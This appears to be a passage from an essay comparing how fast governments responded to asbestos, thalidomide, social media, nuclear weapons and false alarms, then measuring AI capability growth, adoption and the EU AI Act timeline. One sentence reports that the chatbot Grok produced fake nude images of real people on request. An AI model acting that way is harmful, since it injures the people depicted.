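The British government ordered a proper survey of asbestos workers only in the late 1920s. Of the 363 workers examined, a quarter had asbestosis. The rate was 66 per cent among those employed for at least twenty years, and nobody employed for less than four years had it. In 1931 Britain introduced the world's first rules on asbestos dust.

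Those rules covered only parts of the manufacturing process, and the authorities had brought only two prosecutions under them by 1968. The rules also did not protect the people who installed the finished product. In 1964 the American doctor Irving Selikoff reported on 392 insulation workers with at least twenty years' exposure, of whom 339 had asbestosis. The date of the first binding measure alone therefore makes Britain's response look much better than it was.

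#### Diseases that take decades to appear

Lung cancer typically appears 20 to 25 years after a worker first breathes asbestos, and mesothelioma after about 40. Gee and Greenberg call the resulting gap in knowledge the "latency lacuna". Suppose a factory halves its dust in 1950. Workers who die of lung cancer in 1955 fell ill because of dust they breathed in the 1930s, so the managers can say that conditions have improved and current workers are safe. Nobody can test that claim until the 1970s, and by then the factory may have cut its dust again, so the managers can make the same claim.

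People made this argument from 1906 onwards. When Gee visited factories as a union adviser in the 1980s, workers also told him about the healthy pensioners who came to the annual party, a group that excluded everyone who had died of asbestos disease.

The diseases caused by asbestos also came to light one at a time. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll found that long-serving workers at an asbestos factory in Rochdale had ten times the normal risk of lung cancer. The company's directors tried to stop him from publishing. In 1960 doctors in South Africa reported 47 cases of mesothelioma and found past exposure to asbestos in 45 of them, including people who had played on waste dumps as children. A few months' exposure could be enough to cause mesothelioma.

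The European Environment Agency calls this pattern "harm expansion" and also finds it with lead, tobacco and radiation. Regulators who set an exposure limit based on the first known disease may leave people at risk of diseases identified later. Britain's revised asbestos rules of 1969, for example, still took no account of cancer.

#### The bans

Britain banned all asbestos in 1999, 101 years after Deane's report. By then asbestos cancers were killing about 3,000 people a year in Britain, and researchers expected between 250,000 and 400,000 deaths in western Europe over the next 35 years. A study for Greenpeace estimated that the Netherlands could have spared about 34,000 of its expected 52,600 victims by banning asbestos in 1965 instead of 1993.

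Asbestos saved some lives by preventing fires, and in 1967 *The Lancet* described it as often irreplaceable. But some American refineries had been insulating their pipes with mineral wool since the 1940s, and by the 1970s most uses of asbestos had substitutes. Producers' cartels held the substitutes back, and asbestos stayed cheap because its makers paid little of the cost of the illness it caused.

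With asbestos, the longest delay was in deciding to ban it. Detecting asbestosis took 32 years, from 1898 to 1930. By 1964 most experts accepted that asbestos causes mesothelioma, and Britain took another 35 years to ban it. The ban stopped most new use, but people who had already breathed the dust will keep falling ill for decades.

The United States took even longer. The EPA banned most uses of asbestos in 1989, but a federal appeals court overturned most of that ban two years later. In 2024 the agency tried again with a rule against chrysotile, or white asbestos, the only type that American companies still imported. The rule prohibits its manufacture, processing, distribution and commercial use, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration backs off asbestos rule repeal*, but some chlorine plants have up to twelve years to replace the material.

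In June 2025 the Trump administration asked for a 30-month pause to reconsider the Biden-era asbestos ban (Silva, 2025, *EPA takes steps to reconsider Biden asbestos ban*). Three weeks later it changed its mind and kept the ban, which Borst (2025, *EPA upholds Biden-era asbestos ban*) called a "sudden U-turn". Industry lawyers still argue in court that the ban goes too far, while unions and health groups argue that it should be stricter. At a hearing on 1 June 2026, the judges questioned only whether either side had the right to sue (Borst, 2026, *EPA defends Biden-era asbestos ban in court*).

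### Thalidomide

The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in October 1957. Huge doses did not kill laboratory rodents, so the company advertised it as exceptionally safe, and customers could buy it without a prescription. Many women took it for morning sickness. Companies sold it in more than forty countries.

By 1959 doctors were telling Grünenthal, the West German maker of thalidomide, that some long-term users had nerve damage in their hands and feet. Paediatricians were also seeing more and more babies with missing or shortened limbs, but nobody publicly connected the drug with birth defects until 1961. That year William McBride, an Australian obstetrician, and Widukind Lenz, a paediatrician in Hamburg, independently began to suspect it. Lenz telephoned Grünenthal in mid-November. The company withdrew the drug in West Germany less than two weeks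 later, after a newspaper had printed the allegation.

The response was very fast once somebody had identified the danger to unborn children, but it still came too late for more than 10,000 babies. Thalidomide does its damage between about three and five weeks after conception, when many women do not yet know that they are pregnant, and a single tablet can be enough. Affected babies continued to be born in West Germany until the summer of 1962 because their mothers had taken the drug before it was withdrawn.

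Detecting the harm took the longest. The defects became visible only months after a woman took the drug, few countries kept registers of birth defects, and doctors at different hospitals each saw only a few cases. Better monitoring might have saved thousands of children, but it would have done little to settle the dispute over lead.

#### Approval before sale

Thalidomide never went on general sale in the United States. The American manufacturer Richardson-Merrell applied for a licence in September 1960, and the Food and Drug Administration gave the file to Frances Kelsey, who had just joined the agency. At the time, approval was automatic after sixty days unless the agency objected. Kelsey repeatedly found the evidence of safety inadequate and asked for more. After reading reports of nerve damage from the drug in a British medical journal, she also asked for evidence that it was safe in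 pregnancy. Richardson-Merrell withdrew its application in March 1962.

Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer who withheld approval of thalidomide in the United States, could do so without knowing that it caused birth defects, because the company had to show that the drug was safe. Without an approval system, a regulator has to show that a product is harmful while people are already using it. Detecting a harm and agreeing on it may take just as long with an approval system, but few people use the product in the meantime, and their number doesn't grow.

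The FDA's refusal to approve thalidomide did not protect everyone in the United States. Richardson-Merrell had given more than two million tablets to over a thousand doctors for what it called clinical trials, and the FDA later counted 17 affected children in the country, including some whose mothers had got the drug abroad. An approval system also depends on reviewers who are willing to refuse drugs. Canada reviewed drugs before sale too, but it licensed thalidomide and left it on the market until March 1962, more than three months after the German withdrawal.

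Americans also learned of the danger from harm to children in other countries. Kelsey delayed the drug long enough for evidence to arrive from births in Germany and Australia. If every country had held back, doctors would have had to discover the effect in clinical trials, which at the time seldom looked for harm to unborn children. The animal tests then in use might have missed it too, since rats and mice are much less sensitive to the drug than people.

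The United States had an approval law because of an earlier disaster. In 1937 a medicine dissolved in a poisonous liquid killed more than a hundred people, and Congress began requiring evidence of safety the following year. After thalidomide, Congress also required evidence that a drug worked and abolished automatic approval. In 1963 Britain set up a committee to review new drugs.

Requiring approval also has drawbacks. The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the stricter American law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half, and critics blame delays in approval for the deaths of patients who could not get useful medicines. Approval is easiest when a product reaches the public through a few companies and a trial can reveal its effects within months. It would have been less effective against asbestos, whose worst effects took decades to appear.

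### Social media and children

No government required social media companies to show that their products were safe for children before releasing them. Facebook opened to anyone aged 13 or over in 2006. Instagram launched in October 2010, had a million users by December, and reached a billion in June 2018, doubling about every nine months on average. According to the Pew Research Center, 23 per cent of American teenagers had a smartphone in 2011 and 95 per cent had access to one in 2018.

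Parents and doctors had worried about social media from the start, but the first widely debated warning that outsiders could check came in November 2017, when nearly all teenagers already had the technology. The psychologist Jean Twenge and colleagues used large public surveys to show that depressive symptoms among American teenagers had risen since about 2010, especially among girls, and that teenagers who spent more time on screens reported more symptoms.

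#### Is the harm established?

Those who think social media is to blame for worsening teenage mental health, such as the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt, point to the timing. The share of American high-school girls who reported persistent sadness or hopelessness rose from 36 per cent in 2011 to 57 per cent in 2021. They also have evidence beyond correlation. Facebook reached American colleges at different times between 2004 and 2006. The economists Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin used these dates as a natural experiment and reported in 2022 that students' mental health worsened after Facebook arrived at their college. The students were young adults using a much simpler product, so the result may not apply to a 13-year-old on Instagram.

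Sceptics reply that teenagers may spend more time online because they are unhappy. In 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed data on more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4 per cent of the differences in their well-being. Haidt and Twenge object that this average combines television with social media and boys with girls, which may hide a larger effect on girls who use social media heavily. In December 2023 a committee of the US National Academies concluded that the research did not show that social media was changing adolescents' health across the population. The committee accepted that social media harms some young people and gives others friendship and support.

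The companies hold some of the most useful evidence. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, released internal research in which staff had concluded that Instagram made body image worse for one in three teenage girls. The company replied that the figure referred to girls who already had such concerns, and that many teenagers said Instagram helped them with other problems. Court filings made public in November 2025 described an internal study from 2020 in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression and anxiety. The plaintiffs said that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had suppressed the result, while Meta said it had stopped the study because the method was flawed. Outside researchers could have settled some of this years earlier with access to the data.

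Whether the harm lasts is even less certain. Suicide is irreversible, and in 2022 a British coroner found that online material about self-harm had contributed to the death of Molly Russell, who was 14. Far more children become anxious or sleep badly, and nobody knows whether these effects last into middle age, because the first children to grow up with smartphones are only in their twenties. The evidence of permanent harm to a whole generation is much weaker than it is for lead.

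#### Age limits and court cases

Australia passed a law in November 2024 requiring the main social media platforms to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts. It took effect on 10 December 2025, with fines of up to A$49.5 million. The government reported in January 2026 that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. By early 2026, Denmark, France, Malaysia and Spain had announced plans for their own age limits.

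Supporters of a legal limit argue that parents cannot solve the problem individually, because a child who quits a platform alone loses touch with friends who stay. Opponents argue that children will get around the limit or move to less supervised sites, that age checks threaten everyone's privacy, and that isolated teenagers will lose support. Reddit, one of the platforms covered, challenged the law in Australia's High Court.

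In the United States, pressure on social media companies has come largely through the courts. Federal law protects platforms from most claims about what their users post, so plaintiffs have concentrated on design features such as endless scrolling and autoplay. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta had misled consumers about children's safety and imposed $375 million in penalties. The next day a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube negligent towards a young woman who had used their products since childhood, and awarded her about $6 million. Both companies said they would appeal. Under the American standard for civil cases, the Los Angeles jury had to decide only whether the products more likely than not harmed one person, so its verdict does not establish that social media explains a national trend.

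The longest part of the lag has been the wait for researchers to agree about the harm, and they still disagree nine years after Twenge's paper. Australia set an age limit without waiting for them. Parson recommends this approach in his study of regulation when delay could allow serious harm and the rules are easy to revise. The Australian law requires an independent review within two years of taking effect. Researchers can compare Australian children with those in countries without a limit, and may learn more about the disputed harm than they could when nearly every teenager everywhere had an account.

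## What the historical record can and cannot show

Governments limited CFCs and banned blinding lasers before the worst harm occurred, but they acted on leaded petrol and asbestos long after it had. Counting such examples would not show which response is normal, because people usually choose them with an outcome in mind.

### How writers choose their cases

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons* reports mostly cover late responses, and the GW Regulatory Studies Center drew up a similar list as a lesson for AI. The Center's list includes the Morris worm, a program that a student accidentally released in 1988 and that stopped about a tenth of the early internet, and the birth of the first gene-edited babies in China in 2018. In both cases, the authorities set up emergency teams or wrote rules afterwards. Schubert's list is slanted the other way because it collects averted catastrophes.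 CFCs can go on either kind of list, since the agency included them in its late lessons but many writers treat the Montreal Protocol as a model of timely action.

Successes are also harder to recognise than failures. A disaster leaves victims and often an inquiry. When people remove a danger in time, the result looks the same as if the danger had never existed. Programmers spent years repairing the Y2K bug, and some people took the quiet New Year as proof that the repairs had been a waste of time.

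The representative sample that one of Schubert's readers called for would avoid the slant in these lists, but nobody seems to have collected one.

### False alarms

*Late lessons* did look for precautions that had proved unnecessary. For the 2001 volume, its editors asked industry representatives for examples and received none they could use. In the 2013 volume, *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (Hansen and Tickner) collected 88 cases that other writers had described as overregulation. The analysis first appeared in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007).

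A case counted as a genuine false alarm if a government had imposed some measure because it suspected a risk, and later evidence gave at least 67 per cent confidence that the risk was not real. Only four cases qualified.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
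| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 | Nitrites in bacon |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

Damage to the ozone layer is one of the 28 real risks. Critics of environmental regulation were still calling it a false alarm in 1994, seven years after governments adopted the Montreal Protocol.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that the fear of false alarms is misplaced, but their figures don't fully support this. If every unsettled case turned out to be harmless, false alarms could rise from 4 to 36, or 41 per cent of the sample. The sample also contains only alarms that somebody had already criticized, so it cannot show what share of all precautions are unnecessary. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox objected in 2007 that the criteria for a "real" risk were so loose that they could include risks nobody had demonstrated.

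The definition also leaves out harm from alarms that did not lead to regulation. No government restricted the MMR vaccine, but frightened parents in Britain stopped having their children vaccinated.

#### What a false alarm costs

In January 1976 a new strain of influenza infected a dozen soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one of them died. The virus resembled the one behind the pandemic of 1918, and President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole American population. About 40 million people had received the vaccine when the government suspended the programme in December. By then doctors had reported 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, and six deaths. The syndrome was several times as common among vaccinated people as among unvaccinated people. The epidemic never came, but the federal government had spent more than $100 million on the programme and later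 paid $83 million in compensation.

One of the government's advisers had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic. This would have kept both choices open, in line with the theory of quasi-option value, but waiting for information is valuable only if there will still be time to act on it. Officials thought that distributing the vaccine after such a sign would take too long and that people would die in the meantime.

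The other three false alarms did less harm. The United States required a cancer warning on the sweetener saccharin because it caused bladder cancer in rats, though scientists now think the mechanism doesn't operate in people. The Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize in 1971 to make up for a crop disease that turned out to be mild. Regulators held back food irradiation, which kills bacteria, from the late 1960s until the early 1980s. By one official estimate, irradiating a tenth of American poultry would have saved up to $50 million a year.

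Hansen and Tickner argue that governments can usually correct a false alarm quickly. That was true of swine flu, where the question was settled in one winter, but food irradiation took more than a decade. Even so, both false alarms did little harm compared with asbestos or lead. For a danger that might be permanent and worldwide, a government could reasonably accept many false alarms to avoid one late response.

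### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are hard to classify as a success or a failure. In the discussion of *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, one reader quoted Scott Adams, who counted nuclear war among the disasters humanity had seen coming and avoided. Another reader replied that decades of confrontation, several close calls and the unexpected collapse of the Soviet Union did not amount to finding a way to avoid nuclear war.

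In June 1945 a group of scientists working on the American atomic bomb warned that using it in a surprise attack would set off an arms race. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put all atomic energy under international control, with inspections. The Soviet Union rejected the plan and tested its own bomb in 1949. By 1986 the world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads.

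The United States and the Soviet Union did not agree to cap their missile numbers until 1972, and large cuts began only after further treaties in 1987 and 1991. These treaties redirected the technology, but by the time large cuts began, both countries had been adding to the danger for more than forty years.

#### Near misses

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan described many close calls he had found in American military records. During the Cuban Missile Crisis in October 1962, a guard at an air base in Minnesota shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. The wrong alarm rang at a base in Wisconsin, and pilots ran to fighters armed with nuclear weapons, believing that a war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway flashing his lights to stop them.

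Two days later American ships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. By some accounts, its captain ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo, and another senior officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it.

Warning systems have also failed. In November 1979 a training tape made American computers display a full-scale Soviet attack. In September 1983 Soviet satellites picked up sunlight reflecting off clouds and reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors it was a malfunction. In January 1995 Russian radar operators mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible missile, and President Boris Yeltsin activated the briefcase from which he could authorise a nuclear strike.

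#### Arms control in 2026

The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, New START, expired on 5 February 2026. It had limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads, according to RAND's *New START’s Expiration Will Make the World Less Safe* (2026). President Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the main limits while the two countries negotiated. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reports that President Trump turned him down.

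SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) estimates that nine countries had 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026, 2,100 to 2,200 of them on high alert. The total has fallen since the Cold War because Russia and the United States dismantled old warheads faster than states deployed new ones, but SIPRI expects it to start rising. China, with about 620 warheads, is expanding its arsenal fastest. In May 2026, members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty failed to agree on a final document for the third review conference in a row.

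On 19 November 2026 the presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement contained no steps towards limiting arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). But President Xi Jinping did not repeat China's usual condition that the other two countries first make deep cuts. The next day the Russian deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there were no grounds to speak of a renewed arms control dialogue, the Russian news site Lenta.ru reported.

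#### Control or luck

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz credited deterrence with preventing nuclear war. He argued that leaders with nuclear weapons behave cautiously because anyone can see how destructive a nuclear war would be. Scott Sagan, who debated him for years, replied that large organisations handle the weapons and make mistakes however cautious their leaders are. Robert McNamara, the American defense secretary during the Cuban missile crisis, came to believe that "it was luck that prevented nuclear war".

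Much of the disagreement is about how close each incident came to war. If Petrov had reported an attack, his superiors could still have doubted him, and ground radar would soon have shown no missiles. Those who credit control point to these remaining checks, while those who credit luck point out that Soviet leaders would have had only minutes to decide. Relations with Washington were also very tense, and the Soviet air force had shot down a Korean airliner less than a month earlier.

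Both may be partly right. Suppose each of ten near misses had a 1 in 20 chance of leading to war. The chance of escaping all ten would be 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent. Even with checks good enough to keep each risk that low, avoiding war would have taken some luck.

The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 fits either view. India struck air and missile bases that probably had nuclear roles, and both governments then took steps to avoid escalation.

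### What survivors can infer

As of 2026, the world has gone 77 years without a nuclear war since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. If the annual chance of nuclear war is a constant p, the chance of 77 years without one is (1 − p)^77.

| Annual chance of nuclear war | Chance of 77 years without one | Chance of at least one in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | 10% |
| 1% | 46% | 63% |
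| 5% | 2% | 99% |

Survival so far counts strongly against a 5 per cent annual risk of nuclear war, but it is only about twice as likely at 0.1 per cent as at 1 per cent. Someone who began by thinking those two risks equally likely should now favour the lower one by two to one. The difference matters because at 1 per cent a year, a nuclear war within a century is more likely than not.

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that the historical record also makes catastrophes that could wipe out humanity look rarer than they are, because no one survives to look back on the ones that kill everyone. The paper applies this argument mainly to natural disasters. Suppose such a catastrophe had a 50% chance of happening, and humanity had a 10% chance of surviving it. Out of 1,000 planets like Earth, the catastrophe would happen on 500, and people would survive on 50 of those.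 People would then be alive on 550 planets, but only 50 of these, or 1 in 11, would have the catastrophe in their past. The true chance was 1 in 2, which is 5.5 times as high.

In general the factor is (1 − P + PQ)/Q, which grows without limit as Q approaches zero. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) had made a similar point in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* about events that might destroy the whole planet. They used the ages of planets as evidence that did not depend on our survival. If such events were common, most observers should find that their planet formed early.

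#### The objection

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, thinks the whole worry is mistaken. The factor of 5.5 measures how rarely survivors will find a catastrophe in their past if the risk is already known to be one half, but people studying history know the record and want to estimate the risk. Their survival is evidence of low risk, because people are more likely to survive when the risk is low. Thomas shows that, over a long record, this effect cancels the bias that Ćirković and colleagues describe, so the observed frequency of catastrophes is a fair guide to the true one.

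Thomas gives the example of a Martian who studies Earth's history. She would have existed whatever happened on Earth, so her survival does not bias her evidence. Someone on Earth who knows the same facts should reach the same estimate. Thomas expects some philosophers to disagree, because on certain theories people should also consider how many observers would exist under each hypothesis, and a catastrophe changes that number.

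The objection seems right for someone who starts without a firm view of the risk. If so, the uneventful record of particle accelerators, Parson's example, is some evidence that they are safe. But the objection doesn't make a short record more informative, and the table above already treats survival as ordinary evidence.

The anthropic effect would be small for nuclear war, because a nuclear war would probably leave survivors who could record it. If Q were 0.9 and P were 0.5, the factor would be only 1.06. The main reason to doubt that the risk is low is that 77 years is a short time. Near misses also show how safeguards fail, although historians know far more about American incidents than about Russian, Chinese or Pakistani ones.

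### Conditions for an early response

The table compares nine cases on seven conditions that might explain the timing. The entries describe most of the period between the first warning and the main response, and several are judgement calls. Leaded fuel and asbestos score "partly" on military value because air forces used leaded fuel in aircraft and navies used asbestos in ships. "Time" means that a response at ordinary speed could have come before irreversible harm.

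| Case | Visible harm | Agreed cause | Few producers | Substitute | Low military value | Authority able to act | Time | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Before the worst harm |
| Recombinant DNA | No | No | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Early |
| Blinding lasers | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Early |
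| Mirror bacteria | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Early so far |
| Leaded petrol | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Late |
| Asbestos | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Late |
| Thalidomide | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Late |
| Social media | Disputed | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Unknown | Late, if the harm is lasting |
| Nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No | Disputed |

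Time comes closest to separating the early cases from the late ones, but almost by definition, since a response is early only if it comes before the harm. Visible harm is more common when the response is late, partly because a slow response gives harm more time to appear. In three of the four early cases, people acted on an argument about what might happen.

Having few producers doesn't distinguish the timely cases from the late ones, because most of the late cases had few producers too. Substitutes and low military value distinguish them better. Users of CFCs and armies that might have bought blinding lasers could give them up without losing much. Governments could not give up nuclear weapons so easily, as we would expect from Dafoe's account of competition between states. But having a substitute is not enough, since doctors had other sedatives when they prescribed thalidomide.

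These comparisons are weak evidence because there are few cases and many possible explanations. Leaving out nuclear weapons, whose result is disputed, there are eight cases. If we filled in a column for those eight by tossing a coin, it would match the early or late result in at least six of them about 14 per cent of the time. With seven such columns, the chance that at least one would match that well is about two in three. A condition can therefore seem to explain the timing when it has nothing to do with it.

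Comparing countries that faced the same danger at the same time is more reliable. The contrast between West Germany and the United States over thalidomide is good evidence for requiring approval before sale, although Canada also required approval and still allowed the drug.

### When warning shots lead to agreement

A warning shot is a limited harm or near miss that reveals a larger danger and could prompt action. Some people who expect AI to be dangerous hope a warning shot will persuade governments to cooperate. Past warning shots have had very different results.

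The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979 released little radiation, but about 140,000 people left their homes. The United States tightened its rules, and its nuclear companies founded an institute to inspect one another's plants. Other governments studied the accident but treated it as an American problem, and no treaty followed.

A reactor exploded at Chernobyl in the Soviet Union on 26 April 1986 and spread fallout across Europe. The Soviet government said nothing until workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation two days later. By the end of September, governments had adopted two binding conventions, one requiring countries to report such accidents and the other covering assistance after them.

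Several things made this speed possible. The fallout had an obvious source and crossed borders, so many governments had the same complaint. The International Atomic Energy Agency already had experts who could draft a treaty, and the Soviet Union was a member. The conventions also required little of governments, since they dealt mainly with what to do after an accident. Governments did not adopt a treaty on the safety of the reactors themselves until 1994. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011, which received the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl, they agreed only on a voluntary action plan.

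COVID-19 did far more harm than either accident, spread to almost every country, and came after earlier warnings. The SARS outbreak of 2003 led governments to strengthen the international rules on reporting diseases in 2005, and the Ebola epidemic of 2014 led to more calls for preparation. But when the pandemic came, rich countries bought most of the early vaccines for themselves, and the United States and China quarrelled over the virus's origin. Members of the World Health Organization decided in December 2021 to negotiate a pandemic agreement and adopted one in May 2025. It cannot force any country to comply, the United States stayed out, and negotiators postponed the rules for sharing samples of dangerous pathogens.

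The size of the harm does not predict the strength of the agreement. The Cuban Missile Crisis killed very few people, yet within a year the American and Soviet governments had set up a direct communications link and, with Britain, banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. The crisis had frightened both governments, and they could take these steps without giving up their weapons. They took another nine years to agree on limits to missile numbers.

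The comparison has its own selection problem because these events are all famous, and historians are less likely to remember a near miss that nobody acted on. Among the remembered cases, the quickest agreements were narrow, and the Chernobyl conventions came from an agency that governments had founded 29 years before the accident.

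## Speed

A response is in time only if the response lag is short compared with the danger's doubling time. For AI, people disagree about what is doubling. Models improve at one speed, people and businesses adopt them at another, and harm may grow at a speed that matches neither. The estimated deadline is very short if harm grows as fast as models improve, but comfortable if it grows only as fast as businesses adopt AI.

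### How fast models improve

The best-known measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. It pays skilled professionals to do software tasks, records how long they take, and gives the same tasks to AI agents. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled professional, that METR predicts the model will complete half the time.

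METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against treating a model's time horizon as the time it can work alone. A two-hour horizon is closer to what a new hire unfamiliar with the project could do in two hours, and only on self-contained tasks that a computer can mark. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

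The horizon doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025, according to Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In January 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 held the record at about five hours, and Cotra guessed that the record would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, reached about 12 hours. The confidence interval for that estimate was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had too few long tasks. By May METR was marking every reading above 16 hours as unreliable.

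*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest update, adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months for the original chart and reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially. The models did worse on tasks where success depends on judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

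The trend is more certain than any single estimate of the time horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent, although a systematic error could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. However, some doublings are harder to achieve than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) shows that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take people two minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

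Another measure is pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of its training. In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on the company's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has since fallen by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast.

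The pseudonymous gw (2026) offers a more mundane explanation in *gw's Shortform*: OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research at once. If so, the pace should slow again. Anthropic's chief science officer Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code. Broader capability indexes show no matching break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR researchers suspect this mismatch arises because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer outputs.

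Ordinary work is harder for the models than test tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared an extrapolation of METR's trend with data that OpenAI and Google had published about their employees' use of AI. The extrapolation implied that models could complete tasks of 26.7 hours with 80 per cent reliability in September 2026, while the companies' data imply about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. Critics replied that some workplace tasks may be impossible for anyone, which would lower the figures. But Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, also found a gap after giving six leading models real tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group. None met Epoch's standard for an employee.

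### How fast people take it up

ChatGPT's weekly users grew eightfold in about two years, from 100 million in 2023 to over 800 million in October 2025, according to Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* (October 2025). OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026) put the company's total at 1.2 billion, roughly 50% more than the October 2025 figure.

Businesses have been slower to adopt AI. According to Census Bureau survey figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), a quarter of US businesses use AI, though the share is more than 60 per cent among computing and publishing firms. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), only 37 per cent of companies reported that AI had any effect on operating profit, and that share had not grown. Much of the use is also infrequent. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees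 Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53 per cent of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 per cent used it daily.

### How long a law takes

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal required providers of "high-risk" AI, such as systems used in hiring, credit scoring and medical devices, to manage risks, keep records and arrange human oversight. It had no rules for general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released nineteen months later. The European Parliament and national governments added such rules during negotiations and reached a deal in December 2023. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

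The high-risk duties were to begin in August 2026 for most uses and in August 2027 for AI built into products that the EU already regulated. But the technical standards that companies needed were late. On 27 July 2026, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Most high-risk duties will therefore begin six years and seven months after the proposal, unless they are postponed again. The full response lag is longer, because warnings preceded the proposal and duties take time to reduce a danger.

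Other parts of the Act took effect faster. Duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT appeared. The Digital Omnibus banned apps that make fake nude images of real people, and the ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*. That was eleven months after a scandal over Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, which had produced such images on request. People could agree on the cause of the harm without years of research, and legislators were already considering a suitable bill.

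The lag model shows how much a quantity would grow in six years and seven months if it kept doubling at its measured rate.

| What is growing | Doubling time | Growth in 6 years 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Task length, 2019–2025 trend | About 7 months | About 2,500 times |
| Task length, faster recent trend | About 4 months | About 900,000 times |
| ChatGPT's weekly users, 2023–2025 | About 8 months | About 900 times |
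| OpenAI's weekly users, 2025–2026 | About 20 months | About 15 times |

The growth in users cannot last that long, since even fifteen times 1.2 billion is more than twice the world's population. Task length has no such limit, but it does not measure exposure in the sense the model requires. An AI that can complete a task a thousand times longer does not do a thousand times more harm, because harm also depends on who can use the AI, what they want, and how well others can defend themselves.

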